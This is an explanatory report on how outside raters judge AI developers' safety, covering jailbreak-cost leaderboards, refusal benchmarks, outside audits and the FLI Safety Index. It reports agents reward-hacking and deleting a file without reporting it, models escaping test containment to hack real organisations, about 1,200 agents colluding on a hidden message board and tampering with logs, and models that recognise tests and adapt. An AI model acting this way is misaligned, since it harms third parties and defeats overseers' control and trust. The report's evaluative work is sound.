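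Neither California nor the EU appears to have fined a developer for breaking its framework, but the possibility of a fine already gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI got into difficulty over its risk tiers because its promise was specific enough to check. xAI's framework says that the company "may" shut down a system in an emergency, a promise it could hardly break. SaferAI gives more marks for firm commitments, while a cautious lawyer would advise a company to avoid them. Unless the law also sets a minimum for what a framework must promise, the companies with the vaguest frameworks will find it easiest to comply.

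## Testing the companies' models

Some raters test the models rather than the companies' documents, because a company can reword its safety framework without changing how its models respond to someone who wants to make a nerve agent. In 2026 these raters mostly tested whether a model resists misuse and whether it behaves properly as an agent, carrying out long tasks with little supervision.

### The cost of defeating the safeguards

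On 29 July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard. For the leaderboard, FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models under the same conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat each model's safeguards. According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), developers had until then described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with the previous one.

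The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological weapons or hacking. They generated attacks automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts. The cost of finding a successful attack depends on how rare such attacks are. For example, if each attempt cost $1 and one attack in 50 worked, an attacker could expect to spend about $50 to find one. If no attack works, the researchers can only estimate a minimum cost.

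| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all areas, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

Breaking Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol would probably cost at least 240 times as much as breaking Grok. But an attacker whom Claude refuses to help can use Grok instead, if Grok is capable enough.

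These prices are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's software. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The three-quarters rule also makes the strongest models look a little safer than they are, because a terrorist may need only one answer. FAR.AI held back some attacks, and it warns that a model with no known universal jailbreak is "not certified secure".

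The investor Jaan Tallinn has ties to both FAR.AI and Anthropic. But OpenAI's model did as well as Anthropic's, and a funder's influence would not easily explain a gap this large.

### A minimum standard for safeguards

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which sets out the attacks any frontier model should withstand. Other developers already use every defence it relies on, so a company that falls short can't blame the failure on immature science. FAR.AI suggests governments could require models to meet the standard before public bodies buy them.

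The standard is only a minimum, unlike SaferAI's peer ceiling. Developers will know what to prepare for, so a model could meet the standard and still be weak against other attacks. FAR.AI plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences change.

A failure is better evidence about a company than a pass. It suggests that the company left out protection it could have copied, although it may have judged its model too weak to be dangerous. Another rating is meant to allow for this by scoring capability and safety separately. It identifies the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that most of these are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The reasoning models were much more capable than other models but about equally safe. The same project rated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models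 as consistently low-risk, while the risk of losing control of Grok rose sharply.

### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

A model that refused every request would do perfectly in FAR.AI's test, but nobody could use it. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, counts unnecessary refusals against a model. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines five tests:

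- FORTRESS, from the data company Scale AI, pairs every malicious request with a similar harmless one. Scale Labs says that experts wrote the malicious requests and that a panel of AI models grades the answers.
- CyberSecEval covers help with cyberattacks.
- OR-Bench checks whether models refuse harmless questions that merely sound dangerous.
- Iris Safety is the fourth public test.
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, which Artificial Analysis wrote itself, checks whether refusals hold up when users try common tricks.

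The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. If refusals counted for two thirds, a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100, and one that refused 95% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 93. As with SaferAI's weights, no particular balance is obviously correct. A hospital that uses a model to answer medical questions, for example, may lose more from needless refusals than the index's weights reflect.

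Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and privacy, where it depends on context. These exclusions make the marking easier to defend, but the requests that remain are also the ones companies find easiest to refuse. It is much harder to decide how to answer a question that either a virologist or a terrorist might ask.

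Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind the index with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and two dozen other organisations supported the work. Several of these organisations, including Naver and AI21, build models, so some developers had a say in which harms take priority.

### Agents that cheat

Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on the same day. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The benchmarks test whether models help with chemical and biological weapons and how agents behave while working for ordinary users. Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

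One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to get a good score without doing the job properly. It might tamper with the program that scores its work, or go somewhere it has no permission to go. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios like this one and ran each version of a scenario five times.

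| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
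| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. The test used so few scenarios that the margins of error are wide, and the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. This makes the exact order of the top models uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between 4% and 51%.

Deleting a file is a small harm compared with a pandemic, but Gray Swan justifies the test by arguing that cheating when little is at stake points to bigger problems when more is at stake (quoted in Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). Research that Anthropic published in August gives this some support, as models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously.

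Google's models did much better against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports a 2.3% chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed against Gemini 4 Argon, the best model. The Claude models were just behind Google's. So a business that wants an agent to read strangers' emails might reasonably choose a different developer than a business that wants honest reports on finished work.

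The tracker also has newer results on the safeguards that FAR.AI tested. In Gray Swan's chemical weapons test, 1.4% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 49 attempts on Astra, or 12 on Neon. Google still trails OpenAI, but the two tests can't show how far it has caught up since July, because Gray Swan measures how often single attempts succeed and FAR.AI measured the cost of a reusable attack.

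Gray Swan also holds public contests with prizes for people who defeat a model's safeguards. In one that ran for twelve days in November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. About a quarter of the participants (1,179) succeeded at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is relevant when OpenAI's models come first. Outsiders can't check the results by rerunning the tests because the questions are private. FAR.AI separately found that an OpenAI model had strong safeguards, which is somewhat reassuring, but it didn't measure cheating.

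### Open-weight models

Open-weight models did badly in most of these tests. They cheated more than the leading closed models and were far easier to hijack. The chance of a successful prompt injection, given 15 attacks, was 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a similar safety gap for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was only a few months behind the best American models in capability.

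The testing method may explain part of the gap. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, where separate filters can block a request before the model answers. It runs open models on its own computers without such filters. Mistral's complaint that ratings ignore the controls its customers add would apply to this test too. Which method is fairer depends on the threat. A bank can put filters around an open model, so the test may understate how safely the bank can use it. But a criminal who downloads the model will run it without filters, and the developer can't add them.

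Filters are a weaker excuse when a model cheats, because customers can check an agent's work but would rather have one that does the job honestly. Open weights don't make cheating inevitable either. Two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated more than any of the open ones.

### The benchmarks in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's panel also sees some test results. Four of the nine indicators in its Current Harms domain are sets of public benchmarks: Stanford's HELM Safety and HELM AIR, TrustLLM, and a group from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. If a reviewer gives all nine indicators equal weight, these four determine 4/9 of the grade in one of six domains, or about 7% of a company's overall grade.

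Stanford created HELM Safety because companies were choosing their own tests. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cites a finding that only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used on the leading models by March 2024. HELM Safety runs every model through the same five benchmarks, which cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

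These benchmarks are too easy for most current models. One of them, HarmBench, has 400 harmful requests. The original version disguised them with 16 methods of attack, but HELM Safety asks for each one directly, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*. A model can refuse all 400 and still comply with a harmful request from an attacker who has $58 to spend. The lab lists HarmBench as saturated, meaning that models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* says the same of the benchmark HELM Safety uses to detect needless refusals.

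Bad results on such a test are more informative than good ones, which show only that a model meets a minimum standard. The panel told Mistral to improve its weak results. The Future of Life Institute says Alibaba did better on the benchmarks than the panel expected, but Alibaba still got an F for Risk Assessment. A company can train its model to refuse obviously harmful requests without publishing any serious tests of what the model could do if it complied.

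### From a model to its developer

Good results in these tests are some evidence of a developer's care. FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. Safeguards also cost money to run and sometimes annoy legitimate customers, so a company that keeps them has accepted some commercial loss for safety. But results can vary widely between models from the same company. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and its newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Both companies probably found better training methods rather than becoming several times more careful, and those methods may or may not work on the next model.

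Tests of a released product also can't show how a company uses its models internally. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had carried out the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Eight days later, FAR.AI named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the two best-protected models. These findings can both be true because FAR.AI tested whether outsiders could get dangerous help from the model, while the attack happened during OpenAI's own testing, when the model was working on a hacking challenge OpenAI had set.

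Anthropic, the other company whose model held up, had a similar problem, so resistance to jailbreaks does not guarantee that a model will act only as authorised. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that models from both companies escaped internal testing and hacked into other companies. Stokel-Walker writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British safety evaluation in August found that agents running on the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online.

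Other parts of a developer's safety practices can't be judged from a model's answers. A tester who sends questions to Claude can't learn whether a thief could copy the files that contain it, or whether Anthropic's safety staff could stop a launch. A model that happened to be harmless would pass every test even if the company's leaders had overruled its safety team.

### Models that recognise a test

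Test results are useful only if models behave much the same outside the test, which developers now doubt. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model stayed within the limits of its task better than its predecessor, but also that awareness of being tested limits what such results show. By December, OpenAI was saying that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a report from The Decoder listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page.

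Even a modest amount of test recognition could reverse a ranking. Suppose one model cheats on 20% of real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests and never cheats on those. Its measured cheating rate is 20% × 5% = 1%. A second model cheats on only 5% of real tasks but never recognises a test, so its measured rate is 5%. The tracker would rank the worse model first. More capable models are probably better at recognising tests, which would tend to favour the leading developers.

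Some critics suspect that OpenAI's improvement is partly of this kind. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Astra came out less than two months after Sol and probably had similar training, so OpenAI would have needed to fix serious cheating very quickly. This evidence is circumstantial, since OpenAI may well have found a fix that it hasn't described. Gray Swan's 0.8% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra supports OpenAI's account but doesn't prove it. Keeping the questions private stops a model from memorising the answers, but the model could still notice that the situation looks artificial.

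The problem is smaller for tests of safeguards. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents works the same way whether or not the model recognizes a possible test, and a real attacker's messages look much like a tester's. FAR.AI's results are therefore probably less affected than Gray Swan's on cheating. Recognizing a test could also make a model look worse than it is, if it deletes files because it has identified them as fake and the deletion as harmless.

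Tests based on work that people actually wanted done would help, because they should be harder for a model to distinguish from real use than invented scenarios. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex, and found that Astra got roughly half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Outside raters can't build a test like that unless a company gives them its records.

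## Audits, insiders and incidents

Companies let a few outsiders test unreleased models or read internal records, and employees sometimes report problems their employer would rather keep quiet. Accidents can also show how a company works in practice. A developer has less control over this evidence than over its safety framework, but it still decides which outsiders get access and often what they may publish.

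### Outside testing before release

Four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index have named the outsiders who tested their flagship model before its release. The Future of Life Institute collected the terms of this testing from model cards and the companies' survey answers.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Control over findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Pre-release versions, including the model's written reasoning | Testers may publish after company review |
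| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK and US government institutes, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio | Version without training to refuse, no filters | Pre-release results need OpenAI's approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Filters switched off | Google DeepMind writes the summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and Deloitte | Version without training to refuse, no filters | Not stated |

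Depth of access matters because a tester whose requests keep being refused learns about the safeguards but not what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. OpenAI and Meta each provided a version of a model that they had not trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also showed the British institute how its monitoring system works.

Testers had little time, though. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave them at most two to three weeks of continuous access. Google DeepMind had allowed three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition.

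Some companies have become more open about outside testing since that edition, when Meta had reported none for Llama 4 and Google DeepMind had not named its testers. xAI has become less open. In 2025 it told the institute that unnamed outsiders had been given more than five weeks' access to its model. In 2026 it skipped the survey, and its model card gives no details of any outside testing. Z.ai said it had commissioned none, and the institute found no public mention of any at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral.

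Testing before release also misses part of the danger, because companies use models internally first. OpenAI did this before its outside testers had finished. A research prototype that a company never plans to release may get no outside testing, and one such prototype took part in the July attack on Hugging Face.

### Who pays and who may publish

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, and some decline. It told the Future of Life Institute that it has no financial ties to METR or the two government institutes, and that none of the three depends on it commercially. It said only that Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio have no governance ties to it. Google DeepMind also pays its testers. Both companies say that payment never depends on the results.

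That rules out the crudest kind of influence, but a testing firm also wants to be hired again. Apollo tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, while Irregular and SecureBio worked for both OpenAI and Meta. With so few possible customers, a firm might hesitate to upset any of them. Financial auditors have a similar problem, but they have professional standards and can lose their licences.

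Companies' control over publication is probably a bigger problem than money. SaferAI found that no company's framework promises not to interfere with outsiders' findings, and the terms in the Index's file confirm that companies keep control over them. OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements covering the period before release. OpenAI lets them check its summaries of their work for accuracy, but it has the final say on what its model card reports. Google DeepMind also has the final say over its model cards. OpenAI's testers may freely publish what they find by testing the released model on their own, as other researchers can.

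Companies have a good reason to review reports before publication, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous. However, a company could give the same reason for removing an embarrassing result, and readers would have no way of knowing.

Similar restrictions apply to bug bounties, in which companies pay people for finding ways past their safeguards. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to defeat its safeguards on five biology questions. Both require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements. Google lets researchers decide when to publish, as long as they give it notice. xAI pays only for ordinary security flaws and explicitly excludes the behaviour of its models.

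### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can examine a company's reasoning about its models as well as the models themselves. In March 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic had shared an unredacted version of the report and other material with METR. METR thought the report mostly presented its evidence clearly, but found weak reasoning in several places. It disagreed most with Anthropic about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, because Claude might have recognised that it was being tested.

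A second review, in May, examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) again saw nonpublic material and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This means that Anthropic had not convinced a well-informed outsider that the risk was low, not that METR thought it was high.

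Stein-Perlman had tried to check companies' safety arguments in a similar way, but used only public documents. For an earlier review of Anthropic in 2025, METR received internal documents, got written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees.

The reviews are evidence both for and against Anthropic. Its argument about automated research was weaker than it had claimed, but the company had invited an outsider to check the argument and accepted publication of the unfavourable answer.

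The AI Safety Index largely missed this. One of its indicators is whether independent experts review a company's own safety evaluations, and the file records "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. Both METR reviews appeared before the institute stopped collecting evidence in June. The institute looked at each company's flagship model, which for Anthropic was by then Opus 4.7, so the entry may be correct for that model but misleading about the company. At least one reviewer did credit Anthropic's framework for providing for outside reviews of its risk reports.

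METR still depended on Anthropic for its evidence. If a company withheld a damaging document, a reviewer in METR's position might never learn that it existed.

### What an audit would add

In an audit, an independent party examines a company's internal records, ideally with the right to see anything the auditor considers relevant. The auditor also needs a standard to check the company against. For AI developers, the obvious standard is the company's own safety framework, but a developer can follow its framework without keeping risk low.

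Suppose a company promises to test every new model on biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the score exceeds 50%. Someone auditing the procedure would check whether the company tested the right version of the model, recorded the score correctly and got the required approval. Two competent auditors should usually agree on the answers. But the company could pass the audit even if the test was far too easy, or if a model that scored 40% could already help a terrorist.

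Finding out whether the risk is low requires asking whether the test measures the right thing and whether 50% is a sensible limit. METR asked questions like these about Anthropic. They matter more for safety, but the answers depend on unsettled science, and another expert might have accepted Anthropic's argument.

Illinois's SB 315 requires procedural audits. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the law, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. The auditor must see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law and state whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, which centre on its framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the outcome. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of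 the report within 30 days.

This would fill several gaps in the evidence raters now use. For example, an auditor could check whether a company ran a test described in its model card, while the Future of Life Institute has to take the company's word for it. But as with California's SB 53, a company with a vague framework would pass more easily.

Auditors can also give different levels of assurance. In accounting, limited assurance means roughly that the auditor asked questions, read documents and found no sign of a serious error. Reasonable assurance takes much more work, such as tracing sampled entries back to original records, and lets the auditor state that the accounts are right. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are closer to limited assurance, since METR mostly worked from documents and answers from Anthropic. To give reasonable assurance about a safety test, an auditor would probably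 need the raw logs and the ability to rerun the test.

### The 31 December deadline

Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, more than a year before the Illinois requirement begins. The agreement began with a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls, which the six companies signed in September. The accord is "morally binding", according to the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

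The accord had no dates until the White House published a timetable on 3 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company must also form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

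These promises are voluntary, and the timetable sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Raters will easily be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor, but they will learn little from that until they know what the auditor may see, what standard it will apply and whether it will publish the results.

The accord covers xAI but not Mistral or DeepSeek, the other two companies that failed in the AI Safety Index. It also leaves out Alibaba and Z.ai, so most of the companies that outsiders know least about will remain unaudited.

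Finding suitable auditors may also be difficult. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Many of the organisations with relevant skills already work with the companies. METR, for example, has tested OpenAI's models, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and investigated an incident at OpenAI. A large accounting firm would have more staff and more experience of audits, but it might not notice that a biology test was too easy.

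### Whistleblowing policies and records

An auditor visits for a limited time, whereas employees may see a problem develop over months and are most likely to know if executives have overruled a safety team. In the AI Safety Index, three indicators on how companies treat employees who speak up make up three quarters of the Governance and Accountability domain.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta have disclosed parts of theirs, either in the institute's survey or through related documents, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The other five companies have not disclosed any part of a whistleblowing policy.

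Reviewers liked several features of the policies they could read. Employees can make a report in more than one way, often anonymously. The policies cover concerns specific to AI, such as a breach of the safety framework or a misleading statement to a regulator, and they offer some protection against retaliation. The policies are much weaker on what happens after someone makes a report. Even the best companies scored zero or close to zero on some of the later stages, which include standards for investigating a report and checks on whether the system works.

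A good policy also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Reviewers found that the record contradicted the policy at several companies:

- Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise it. Reviewers also cited other cases of Meta suppressing dissent.
- At OpenAI, they pointed to an employee's alleged firing.
- At Google DeepMind, they cited complaints of retaliation and staff opposition to military contracts.

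The evidence is uneven. Staff opposition to a contract shows that employees disagree with the company, but not that the company punished anyone for saying so. The OpenAI case is an allegation, and employers and former employees often disagree about the reason for a dismissal. The criticism of Meta is better supported, because the company enforced the agreement itself. Employees will probably pay more attention to a company's action against a critic than to the wording of its policy.

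Raters have to be careful with these records, because complaints become public only when someone dares to make them. A company could have no public complaints because everyone there is afraid to speak.

### The July 2026 incidents

The attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on other organisations became public in the same month that the two companies topped the AI Safety Index. The attacks happened during tests of the models' hacking ability, in environments that should have kept the models away from real targets.

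| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool warns OpenAI of suspicious activity by its agents |
| 7–13 July | Period that OpenAI later defines as the Hugging Face incident |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI system |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching its own records and stops its hacking tests |
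| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| 26 August | OpenAI and a team of outside investigators publish reports |

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know whose model was responsible, according to Willison's chronology of the case. OpenAI (2026) then called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident". Its models had escaped a restricted environment on their own and searched for the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI later added that the models had also used accounts on four other services. It shut down the unreleased prototype involved and restricted access to it.

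Anthropic's incidents were less sophisticated. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the test environments, had left a connection open. Claude then gained access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, it reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic informed Irregular on 27 July and began contacting the three organisations the same day. The two it was able to contact had not noticed anything.

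The three Claude models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped once it realised the targets were real. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic about this pattern, although three cases are too few to show a trend.

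Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude mostly believed it was doing an exercise. That may be a fair description of Claude's behaviour, but it does little to excuse Anthropic, because a developer can check whether a test environment has an internet connection even if it doesn't know how to make a model behave well in every situation. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran could have prevented the incidents or revealed them sooner.

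### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had an early warning of the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced the 27 June alert to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on duty decided that the test did not need to stop, and the attack came less than three weeks later.

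OpenAI would have earned credit on a checklist for having the monitoring tool, and the tool worked. The failure was in how people handled the alert, which no rater could have seen from outside. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation that its own models had carried out the attack. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

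Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had broken into real systems. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic did not find until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic had initially dated the earliest case to April.

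Such rare events are hard for an auditor to catch. An auditor who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. Audits of AI testing will therefore need automated searches of complete records, because the small samples that auditors often use for routine paperwork would probably miss the worst cases.

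Anthropic's search still counts in its favour. Nobody outside the company had linked it to these intrusions, and it chose to look for them, report them and encourage other developers to do the same. A company that never searched its logs would have nothing to disclose and might look safer than one that did. OpenAI had less choice about disclosing, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

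### What the ratings had praised

The Future of Life Institute had praised both companies for the kind of work that went wrong. It commended OpenAI for the breadth of its tests and Anthropic for its "strong elicitation", meaning its efforts to draw out everything a model can do. Raters have good reason to value such efforts, because a half-hearted hacking test would reveal little about what a determined attacker could achieve.

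But a more realistic test is also more dangerous if containment fails. Both companies had switched off protections they use in their products so that they could measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI states in its technical report that its product safeguards would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and Anthropic makes a similar claim about its own. None of the Index's six indicators for Risk Assessment covers whether a company keeps its tests contained, so a company could improve its grade by running harder tests without making them more secure.

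Using outside testers did not solve the problem either. The Index gives companies credit for working with firms such as Irregular, which can bring skills and independence that the company lacks. In Anthropic's case, using an outside tester also meant that two organisations were responsible for the test environment, and neither had checked the connection properly. Irregular has begun its own investigation.

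### Six days inside OpenAI

After the attack, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Two came from METR, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems. Redwood Research says that they took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes worse behaviour than a single model leaving its test. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately shared a message board without permission. They worked together for days on ways to cheat and tried to tamper with logs.

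METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Companies could allow the same statement in every outside report on their models. It reveals no secrets, and it would let readers know whether a company had cut something important.

The investigation's scope was narrow, however. OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on that week. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled its own investigation or whether its planned fixes would work. Those fixes include better monitoring and more secure research systems. Before the report appeared, METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, The Decoder reported. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing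 a review in which METR would see all the relevant transcripts and could run the models involved.

One of the most useful questions for anyone rating how careful OpenAI is would be why its staff let the test continue after the warning of 27 June. They made that decision ten days before the period the investigators concentrated on, so the public account of it comes mainly from OpenAI.

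## How the rankings have moved since 2024

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best record of how the ratings have changed, because all four editions use the same letter scale. The first, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies, and the fourth covered nine. The institute describes the Index as biannual, but in early December 2026 its home page still listed the July edition as the latest.

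| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
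| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in every edition, with OpenAI overtaking Google DeepMind in July 2025. Anthropic's score rose by half a point between the first two editions and has barely changed since. Meta rose from last place in 2024 to fourth in the latest edition. xAI placed fifth in the first edition, fourth in the next two and seventh in the latest.

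The six companies that appear in every edition averaged 1.25 in December 2024, 1.57 in July 2025, 1.74 in December 2025 and 1.63 in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), a summary of the second edition, described the early gains as "modest progress by some companies". The fall in July 2026 is mostly due to xAI, which lost 0.52 points.

Some of the early progress probably came from changes in the Index. The Future of Life Institute used 42 indicators in the first edition and 35 in the third. In 2024 Anthropic got a D+ for "Transparency & Communication", while xAI and Zhipu each got a C. A year later the domain was called "Information Sharing", and Anthropic got an A-, while xAI still had a C and Zhipu had slipped to a C-. Anthropic may have become more open, but it seems unlikely that it went from less open than xAI to far more open in twelve months. Because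 the institute rounds grades down, a D+ could represent a score just under 1.7, so the rise to an A- added at least (3.7 − 1.7) ÷ 6 = 0.33 to Anthropic's overall score, more than half of its total gain over the year.

### OpenAI's lost plus sign

OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score fell by only 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ starts at 2.30. If seven reviewers each graded all six domains, a fall of 0.03 in the average of their 42 grades would be a fall of about 1.3 in the total. One reviewer could have caused that by giving OpenAI a C instead of a B+ in one domain.

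The change of panel could also explain the fall in OpenAI's average. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley left after the December edition, and Robert Trager of Oxford joined, so the panel went from eight members to seven. Suppose the two who left had given OpenAI an average of 2.40, and the six who stayed had given it 2.28. The December average would be (2 × 2.40 + 6 × 2.28) ÷ 8 = 2.31. If Trager also gave it 2.28, the July average would be 2.28, even though nobody had changed their mind.

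The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, probably did not cause the drop. They belong to the Current Harms domain, where OpenAI's grade rose from C- to C. Adding Mistral did not affect OpenAI's score either, because reviewers grade each company against fixed standards.

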